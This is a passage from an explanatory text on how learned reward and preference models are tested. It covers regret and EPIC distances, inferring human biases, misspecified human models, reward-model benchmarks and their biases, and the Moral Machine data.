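where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Doubling every score leaves the distance at 0. A reward function and its negative have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1, the largest possible. For the insurance plans, the true scores of A, B and the old plan are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learner's are 0.5, 1 and 0. If the three plans count equally and nothing happens afterwards, the correlation is 0.5 and so is the distance.

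Before computing the correlation, EPIC removes differences that don't affect behaviour, such as the bonus for going to a party that the agent loses again one step later. It does this by converting each reward function $r$ to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the weight given to the next step. The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. Any bonus of the party kind appears again inside the brackets with the opposite sign, so it cancels out.

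Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of policies that are optimal for the learned reward function. In their experiments, the distance also predicted how well such policies performed in environments the learner had never seen. In *STARC* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework for such measures. They describe EPIC as half the distance between the two reward functions after both are put in standard form and rescaled to the same size.

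Computing either regret or EPIC requires the true reward function, so we can use them in laboratory tests but not to check a model of a real smoker's preferences.

### Learning the biases from data

An engineer who knows that people have biases might build one into the learner, as Evans and colleagues did with hyperbolic discounting, but it might be the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumes she discounts the future might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

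Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They trained a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, and Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, used those to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, assuming that the agent was close to optimal.

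The agents moved through 14-by-14 grid mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of agent: an optimal one, the naive and sophisticated discounters of Evans and colleagues, a short-sighted one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where a step would take it. Each kind also had a version with random noise in its choices. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a share of the most it could have earned.

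Averaged over all twelve agents, the version with known rewards scored 89.5 per cent and the version that started near optimal scored 86.4. The same network scored 79.7 under the assumption that every agent was rational with some noise, and 67.0 under the assumption of perfect rationality. Learning the biases therefore helped, but the network was an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 for the version with known rewards. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores by more than learning the biases raised them.

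Their full results are more favourable to learning than that. The exact algorithm beat the version with known rewards on all six agents without noise, but did worse on five of the six with noise, scoring under 10 per cent on two of those. An engineer who expects real people to be noisy might still prefer the network.

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each procedure predicted the agent's moves in new mazes, with the same rewards but different walls. High accuracy is difficult here, because several moves are often equally good. These are the results for the optimal agent:

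| Learning procedure | Share of possible reward (%) | Moves predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with known rewards for most mazes | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network that starts from nothing | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The network that started without assuming the agent was close to optimal predicted best but recovered almost none of the reward, because it could settle on almost any planner-reward pair that fitted. The exact algorithm recovered the most reward and predicted worst. For real people, only prediction accuracy (the right-hand column) is available, and anyone choosing by that measure would have picked the network, which recovered the least reward.

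### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of how people choose will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that they can lead to large ones.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether she likes low or high numbers. She chooses as the learner assumes, except when $\theta$ is below 0.001, meaning she strongly prefers low numbers. Then she is a billion times more likely than the learner expects to pick from a tiny window around one particular number. Suppose the window is at 0.9 and a trillionth wide. She would pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model describes her almost perfectly. But if the learner sees her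 pick 0.9, it infers that she likes high numbers, even though that exact choice is overwhelming evidence that she likes low ones.

Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet such a person, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. For better-behaved choosers they proved a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

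The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, where $\theta^*$ is the reward function's true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

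This holds only if the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the parameters, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, as chocolate becomes more rewarding, someone who already prefers it to vanilla must never switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound without checking the condition could make a terrible inference and never notice. They also assume that the right human model would lead to a single best reward function, which excludes cases where several reward functions fit equally well even though the learner knows how the person plans.

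Hong and colleagues tested the bound on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. Ten people played, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of models of human play, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad. The result is encouraging for a case where the experimenters knew the goal and could copy the players' mistakes.

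In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Alessandro Abate study which errors in the human model an inference can tolerate and how much damage the others do. The kind of error matters as well as its size. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), Milli compares two assumptions about someone who shows a robot what she wants. She may simply be doing the task well, or she may be teaching, and so choosing whatever makes her goal clearest. Milli proves that assuming she is simply doing the task is more robust.

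Ignoring temptation is a much worse mistake. In a model from economics that Milli uses, a person first decides which options to leave herself and later chooses among them under temptation. A learner that treats her as rational throughout cannot recover what she preferred before she was tempted, unless it asks her to compare sets of options. Someone who feels no temptation never gains from having fewer options, so a smoker who would rather spend the evening in a house without cigarettes reveals a preference not to smoke, which the learner could not infer from her smoking. This works only if she foresees that she would give in.

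An agent's bias can even help a learner infer its preferences, if the learner knows about the bias. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021) in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so the learner can see its preference.

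Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose a needless treatment has a loss of $c$ and a missed heart attack has a loss of $1-c$. The best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. If every test were conclusive, doctors with very different values of $c$ would treat the same patients, and no learner could tell the doctors apart. Even a good learning procedure would therefore fail a recovery test made up only of easy cases.

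### Changing the people to fit the model

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and in all of them the engineer tries to fit the model to the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried instead to fit the person to the model. They taught people a driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. The participants then compared short stretches of driving, and the researchers used a program to try to infer the scores from their answers.

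Most such programs assume that people judge a stretch of driving by its partial return, the points earned during it. People could also judge it by its regret, how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal. On one path it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. On the other it drives three moves towards the goal, for −3. The first path has the better partial return, but after taking it the car can finish with a total of at most 40 points. After the second path it can still finish with 45, the best possible total from the start. The regrets are 5 and 0, so by regret the second path is better.

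Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge paths by either partial return or regret. When they displayed one of these figures for each path, groups of about 40 people followed it more closely than a control group did, and the program learned better scores from their answers. This was only a demonstration, since nobody has such figures to display in real use. Training people to calculate these figures also worked, with ten people per group. When the trained people moved on to a different game, those taught partial return still used it, but those taught regret followed it no more closely than the control group did, perhaps because the training had tired them.

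The simplest method was to change the question. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved them towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking another nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the decision-making question again had no significant effect. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move people towards a third standard, but its only significant effect was to move them towards regret.

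Closer agreement with the assumed standard did not always lead to better learning. In the original game, people who had trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, but the scores the program learned from their answers produced good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which doesn't always determine the scores even when people follow it.

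The successes show that people can learn to report a known set of scores in the form that a program expects, which is useful in the same way as clear survey questions. But the participants had been told what each coin was worth. An annotator who judges a chatbot's answers is given no such values, so if training makes her judgements fit the model better, she may be expressing the same preferences more clearly, or she may have stopped expressing some of them.

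The choice of question can also determine the result. A smoker comparing two evenings may choose the one with cigarettes if we ask which had better immediate outcomes, but the one without if we ask which reflected better decision-making. A different model could fit each set of answers perfectly, so whoever wrote the question would have decided what counted as her preference.

### Values and the features that come with them

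*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which pattern a language model learns when two patterns fit a person's choices equally well. In its introductory example, a person always chooses doctors who take time to explain things, and by coincidence they have all been family doctors. An assistant that learned from her record could recommend doctors who explain things or doctors in family medicine, and either would fit her past choices.

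Ashkinaze and colleagues gave each model between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user. Each option in a choice paired a value with a surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the harmless, informal tool or the fair, formal one. The researchers took the values from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and used human raters to select surface features that people considered shallow and for which neither option was obviously better.

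Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the models followed the deeper value 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. All nine scored below 50 per cent, and more examples made almost no difference. Larger models followed the deeper value slightly less often than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow it raised the figure only to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results may not hold for models in use today.

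The low score partly reflects Ashkinaze and colleagues' choice to count the value as the right answer. The examples fit a user who cares about harm and a user who cares about formal writing equally well, so the test measures which explanation a model defaults to when the examples support both. Most people would probably agree that avoiding harm matters more than tone, but this is a normative assumption, and they concede that predicting the choice by value is not always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

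The results of the instructed version are harder to excuse, because the models were told to follow the value. They seem to have had trouble working out which value it was. When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values, models did well at matching them to the options. Human volunteers, who also knew which value the user preferred, predicted the expected choice 91 per cent of the time. Their score confirms that the options were clear, but it doesn't show how often people would pick the value over the style if they had only the examples.

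### An agent made of voters

In all these tests, the experimenter can compare the learned model with one correct reward function. A real person may not have one, if Armstrong is right that her preferences are inconsistent. But an engineer can also build an agent with inconsistent preferences and still find something to check.

An agent could be made of three sub-agents, each with its own ranking of ways to spend an evening. If one option beats all the others on offer in at least two of the three rankings, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, it chooses at random.

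| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | Cinema | Dinner | Dry walk | Wet walk |
| Sub-agent 2 | Dinner | Dry walk | Wet walk | Cinema |
| Sub-agent 3 | Dry walk | Wet walk | Cinema | Dinner |

When offered two options at a time, this agent chooses a wet walk over the cinema, the cinema over dinner, and dinner over a dry walk. A learner that is given only these choices and assumes a consistent ranking will rank the wet walk first and the dry walk last, even though all three sub-agents prefer the dry walk to the wet one.

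The agent has no true overall ranking, because its choices are circular. It takes dinner over a dry walk, a dry walk over a wet one, a wet walk over the cinema, and the cinema over dinner. So we can't say how far the learner's reward function is from the right one. We can still require that a machine never bring about an outcome when every sub-agent ranks another achievable outcome higher. A machine that sends this agent on a wet walk when a dry one was possible fails this test, and we can apply the test without deciding how much weight each sub-agent should get.

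Passing the test is a much weaker result than recovering a reward function, because a machine that always served sub-agent 1 and ignored the other two would pass. The test also works only because we can read the three rankings, and no one has yet found such rankings in a human brain.

### Who wrote the answer

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues ran a recovery test for a more realistic model of choice, in which people compare options imperfectly and an irrelevant extra option can sway them. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (2024), they simulated engineers with different priorities for the front of a car, which has to crumple well in a crash. After about ten questions, the program recommended good designs. But the simulated engineers chose according to the same model that the program used to interpret their choices. The test therefore confirmed that the program can recover priorities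 from people who choose in that way, but did not examine whether anyone does.

De Peuter and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of voting districts to infer what made a district look compact, then compared the result with other people's rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their model scored 0.62 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.16.

Shah and colleagues say that they used simulated agents to have a true answer to compare with. But someone has to invent those agents and decide which of their actions count as mistakes. An engineer could just as easily build agents that choose whatever they value least. A learner designed for such agents would recover their reward functions perfectly, but if applied to the smoker, it would infer that she longs to smoke whenever she is alone.

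## Predicting people's choices, and learning from the errors

A real person has no reward function that an engineer can look up, so researchers usually test a model by how well it predicts choices held out from its training data. Even perfect predictions would be consistent with many reward functions, but models rarely predict perfectly, and their errors can show where they need improvement. An error does not reveal a flaw in the model, however, if no model could have predicted that choice.

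### The highest possible score

Suppose two annotators compare the same pairs of chatbot answers and choose the same answer 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that on every pair, each of them independently gives the majority answer (the one most annotators would give) with the same probability $q$. They agree when both give it and when neither does, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.75$$

and $q$ is about 0.85. A model that always predicts the majority answer will be right about a single annotator 85 per cent of the time. No model can do better, because only chance determines when she departs from the majority. The model also matches each annotator ten points more often than the other annotator does, without knowing anything special about her.

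The highest score a model can reach rises if researchers combine several people's answers. If annotators each independently give the more popular answer 85 per cent of the time, the majority of three gives it 94 per cent of the time, so a model could score 94 per cent on majority labels. A score of 85 per cent would then leave room for improvement, although it is the highest possible score on single annotators' labels.

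In practice some pairs are harder than others, and this changes the ceiling too. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who give the majority answer to a pair, and let $d = 2p - 1$ be the majority's lead. Then for that pair

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

If the lead is 0.71 on every pair, annotators agree 75 per cent of the time and the best possible accuracy is 85 per cent, as before. If they are instead unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, they still agree 75 per cent of the time on average, but the best possible accuracy is only 75 per cent. So when the agreement rate is 75 per cent, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere between 75 and 85 per cent.

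Annotators may split evenly because they can hardly tell the answers apart, or because they hold different values. Suppose half the annotators always prefer blunt answers and the other half always prefer tactful ones, and that this divides them on half the pairs while they all agree on the rest. A model with no information about who is answering can predict at most 75 per cent of the choices correctly, but a model given each annotator's group can predict all of them. If the annotators were instead choosing at random on the disputed pairs, knowing who they were would not help.

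If the groups are unequal, with 70 per cent of people preferring blunt answers, the most accurate anonymous model always predicts the majority's choice. It scores 85 per cent, but it is wrong about the other 30 per cent of people on every question that divides the two groups.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on 2,830 questions of this divisive kind. Each question came from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met the list and one that was written to miss it. In the main test, the reward models were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. The best model got 76 per cent right in its best subject area, and most scored between 60 and 75 per cent. A language model that was given the lists agreed with human raters about which answer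 suited the user on 97.5 per cent of the pairs.

The reward models did better than guessing partly because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, what one user wants overlaps with what everybody wants. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters scored them about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and a model could have used that difference without any information about personal taste. Showing the reward models each user's past questions made them less accurate, because they had never learned to use those questions. A separate program that turned the questions into a list of the user's likely wants restored most of the lost accuracy.

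### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Developers compare reward models on shared sets of test questions. For a while they usually used RewardBench, released in 2024, which gives two answers to each prompt, one better than the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which were written by real chatbot users and had not been published before. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

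The prompts cover six areas. In one, the user adds an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks which answer follows it. In the factual area, an answer counts as accurate if two language models independently classify it as accurate. Another area uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green.

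Few of these labels record people's preferences. Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers because they considered preference labels too subjective. A high score therefore shows mainly that a reward model can recognise a correct, relevant or safe answer. Another benchmark, PPE, comes closer to testing whether a model can predict held-out human choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes PPE's preference section as 16,038 pairs that test agreement with real human preferences.

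Reward models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on its successor. The best model on the newer benchmark in mid-2025 averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3 for judging whether answers followed exact instructions. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) compared several kinds of system and found that this model, with the same average, still led those trained to output a single score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher overall score for a system that combines written marking criteria with a general judgement and automatic checks.

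Scores have risen further on RM-Bench, which tests whether length and formatting keep a reward model from detecting small differences in content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a best average of 96.0, for a model trained with 40 million preference pairs. On the hardest items, several older models in the same list scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so something was biasing them towards the worse answer.

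Newer benchmarks are more specialised. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a benchmark for long documents that varies where in the text an error appears, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports.

### Whether a good score leads to a good system

A developer wants to know how a language model will behave once it relies on the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. The average results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. This strong correlation is unsurprising, since both evaluations measure how well a reward model picks out correct answers.

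Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave weak results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different base model than the language model, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a successful reward model's training recipe rather than simply download the model.

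The difference makes sense because training keeps shifting the language model toward answers that score higher, and it may start writing answers unlike any in the benchmark. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to rank ordinary answers.

Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. It is not yet clear that the specialised benchmarks of 2026 predict results much better. Across only six reward models, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues had a rank correlation with results of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, though they call it a faithful predictor. For counselling conversations with best-of-N sampling, *PRMB* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 for its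 own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a gap too small to show which predicts better.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one reversing it. Overall, a leading model chose each kind about half the time. But it chose the stereotype in roughly 64 per cent of the pairs about gender and only 40 per cent of those about religion. Across 24 models, those ranked higher on the original RewardBench tended to choose stereotypes about race and religion less often, but not those about gender.

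The wording of a prompt also affects a model's score. The highest-ranked of five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely got only 39 per cent right on a set of everyday moral judgements. It got 99.6 per cent right after they rewrote the prompt to say what they were asking for.

### The words that score highest and lowest

Benchmark questions compare only answers that somebody chose to include. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead took ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and had each one score every token in its own vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a scrap of computer code, and the vocabularies held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

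Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One ranked "LOVE" highest and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" highest and put mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Both also ranked ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared in the training data mainly inside offensive answers that annotators rejected, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. A benchmark that compares whole, sensible answers could easily miss this.

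They also compared the reward models with people. On a website called EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages, answering the question "Which do you rank higher?" The reward models scored the same things as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a model and the users was 0.29, which means they put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78 per cent. Some of the differences from the human ranking that the models shared were alarming. The models ranked "Black people" around 6,600th out of more than 7,000 entries, while the users ranked it around 200th.

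The comparison is rough because the website's users aren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they may have taken "rank higher" to mean "consider more important". They put the universe first, and someone can think gravity matters more than compassion without liking it more. The researchers also admit that nobody knows how much these scores affect a finished chatbot, which usually writes whole sentences and stays fairly close to its original behaviour during training. But the wording of a question can't easily explain a difference of several thousand places in the ranking of a group of human beings.

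A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of what it favours comes from that training rather than from human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference remained when both kinds learned from identical preference data, and the underlying language models already differed in the same way.

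### Learning from errors on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors choose whether the car stays in its lane or swerves. The people and animals in its path come in twenty types, including girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs, and they may be crossing legally or illegally. The site collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries.

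With enough data, a researcher can fit a very accurate model without understanding it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, wanted a model that people could understand. They used about 15 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should hit.

Their readable model gives each side a value:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

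Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is how much each is worth. In the second sum, $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the principle's strength. The model began with two principles, a penalty if saving the side means swerving and a penalty if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The usual choice formula turns the two sides' values into a probability. The whole model has 22 adjustable numbers.

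Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with more than three thousand adjustable numbers on the same decisions. The network assumes almost nothing about how people value the characters. It predicted worse than the readable model when trained on little data, but better when trained on millions of decisions, so the readable model had to be missing some regularities in people's choices.

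The obvious way to find them is to list the dilemmas where the readable model is furthest from the data. The trouble is that the data contain noise. If $f(x)$ is the true tendency in dilemma $x$, $y$ is what the researchers recorded and $g(x)$ is the readable model's prediction, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise. A large gap can come from either term, and among millions of dilemmas the very largest gaps are likely to be the ones with freak noise.

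The biggest gap between the predictions and the data shows how badly this can mislead. The car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The readable model had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, and in all of them between 11 and 26 per cent of people killed the humans. They call the odd result noise, but ordinary random variation can't explain it. If the true figure were about 17 per cent, chance would move the average of 649 independent answers by only a point or two. A recording fault or somebody clicking the same answer hundreds of times seems more likely, and in either case a researcher would find no moral principle behind the result.

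So they compared the readable model with the network instead of with the data. The network bases its prediction for each dilemma on all the others, which smooths out such accidents. This works if the network's errors are smaller than the noise, and the researchers tested it on an invented curve whose true shape they knew. They didn't know the true pattern in the real decisions, so they trusted the network once it predicted them better than the readable model did. The comparison can still miss a mistake that both models make, because their predictions won't differ.

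They named the method scientific regret minimisation, because it penalises the readable model only for errors that it could have avoided. ("Regret" here means avoidable error in prediction, not value lost by a policy.)

The two models differed most on dilemmas in which the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one of these dilemmas, about 30 per cent of people let the car stay in its lane. The network predicted 27 per cent, while the readable model predicted 70 per cent.

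An example with invented numbers shows how the readable model went wrong. Suppose saving a human is worth 1 and saving a dog 0.3. Saving the human requires swerving, which subtracts 0.5, and the human is crossing illegally, which subtracts another 1. The human's side then totals −0.5 and the dog's 0.3. From this difference of 0.8, the choice formula gives a 69 per cent chance that people would save the dog. Making every human worth more would correct this prediction, but it would also exaggerate how much people care about saving five humans instead of four.

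Agrawal and colleagues added a separate principle that humans come before animals. In the invented example, a bonus of 1.8 for the human's side would lower the dog's chance to 27 per cent. Another cluster of errors suggested that people favour the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied. The researchers therefore also added the other four: fit against fat, female against male, high status against low, and more lives against fewer.

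They then repeated the whole comparison three times with the improved model, adding finer distinctions and combinations of principles. This is how often each version predicted decisions correctly in dilemmas it had not seen:

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Principles only (swerving and illegal crossing) | 63.0 |
| Values of characters only | 71.9 |
| Both together, the starting point | 75.6 |
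| After adding the six contrasts | 76.0 |
| After all four rounds | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |

The four rounds improved accuracy by 1.2 points, or about one extra correct prediction in every 83. This small gain closed the whole gap in accuracy between the readable model and the network. Little further improvement was possible. Always predicting the majority's recorded answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4 per cent of the time, and even that overstates the highest achievable accuracy, because the majorities came from the same decisions being predicted. If only one person had answered a dilemma, for example, that person's answer would count as the majority, so the prediction would always be correct.

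A model could still become more accurate by fitting quirks of one website, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the discoveries in new experiments with about two thousand people. They registered their predictions in advance. In the later rounds, the rule favouring humans over animals had seemed not to apply fully to criminals. In the new experiments, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

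The second discovery came from choices between a child and an old person. When the child's side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save that side if an adult was added to both sides, as though the adult should have known better. The simple model predicts that adding the adults changes nothing. Three of the four predicted effects were significant. The third discovery was about people who cross where there is no signal. When the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or a large person rather than an athlete, people treated him or her almost like someone crossing illegally. This held in all four tests.

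### What a mismatch can mean

The improved model correctly predicts that people save criminals less often. This doesn't show whether people think criminals' lives matter less, or whether they would be ashamed to learn that they had chosen this way.

Suppose a model predicts that 80 per cent of people will save a particular man instead of a dog, but only 50 per cent do. The table lists five possible explanations, with an observation that would help to identify each.

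| Possible cause | What happened | What to observe next |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Few people answered, or the record is faulty | Show the same dilemma to many new people and see whether the gap disappears |
| A missing consideration | The man is a criminal, and the model ignores this | Change only that detail and see whether people save him more often |
| A wrong model of choice | Many people leave the car in its lane without thinking | Put the dog in the car's lane instead, reword the question, or time the answers |
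| A bias people would disown | They undervalued him because he is a criminal, and would regret it | Show them the pattern in their choices and ask whether they stand by it |
| Disagreement between people | Half of them firmly prefer the man and half the dog | Give the same people several similar dilemmas and see whether they stay on the same side |

More than one cause can be at work. Perhaps some people object to saving a criminal while others never noticed the label.

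Prediction is good at separating noise from everything else, since noise doesn't recur with new people. It can also reveal a missing consideration, as it did for Agrawal and colleagues, if the data include the relevant feature. Disagreement is harder to identify, because if each person answers once and anonymously, a 50–50 split among people with firm views looks the same as everyone choosing at random. Repeated answers from the same people distinguish the two, as long as nobody changes their mind in between. If people have firm views, a model that uses their identities will predict their answers better than one that doesn't.

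An error in modelling how people choose can sometimes be mistaken for something they value. The Moral Machine model includes a penalty for swerving, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as a moral objection to stepping in and killing bystanders. Some of the penalty could instead come from a habit of leaving things as they are. If the objection and the habit lower the chance of swerving by the same amount in every dilemma, no number of these decisions will show how much of the penalty is moral. Timing the answers might help, since people acting from habit may answer faster, but that requires an assumption about how quickly people apply their principles.

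Testing a model by its predictions works least well for considerations that people might disown. Suppose being a criminal lowers a person's value in a model by 1.2. People might value criminals' lives less, or they might value all human lives equally but have a prejudice that shifts their choice by 1.2 at the moment they click. Both explanations predict the same choices in every dilemma, but a car programmed with the first set of values would be more likely to hit a criminal than a car programmed with the second.

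## Asking people whether the model has them right

If a model of people's choices penalizes pedestrians for being criminals, a researcher can show the penalty to the people who made the choices and ask whether they stand by it. Some may call it fair, while others may admit that they answered that way but wish they hadn't.

In an endorsement test, a researcher shows people a model of their own preferences and asks whether it is right. The test can distinguish between models that predict the same choices, because a person can reject a model that predicts her choices perfectly. For example, if we tell a smoker that she wants every cigarette she accepts, and then that she would rather refuse them, she may reject one of the two descriptions.

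A person's reply when asked whether a model has her values right is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to it. We have to assume that what she says about the model, once she understands it, is better evidence of her values than what she does when somebody offers her a cigarette. Most people would accept that assumption, but we also need to know whether she did understand the model and whether she would have said yes to a different one.

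### Two models of the same person

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens and finds organisations that can use it. Its staff used to match donations to recipients by hand, sometimes more than a hundred a day, and a fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations. This was unplanned. The staff were busy and picked recipients who were convenient or came to mind. A program trained to predict their decisions would have learned to distribute donations in the same way.

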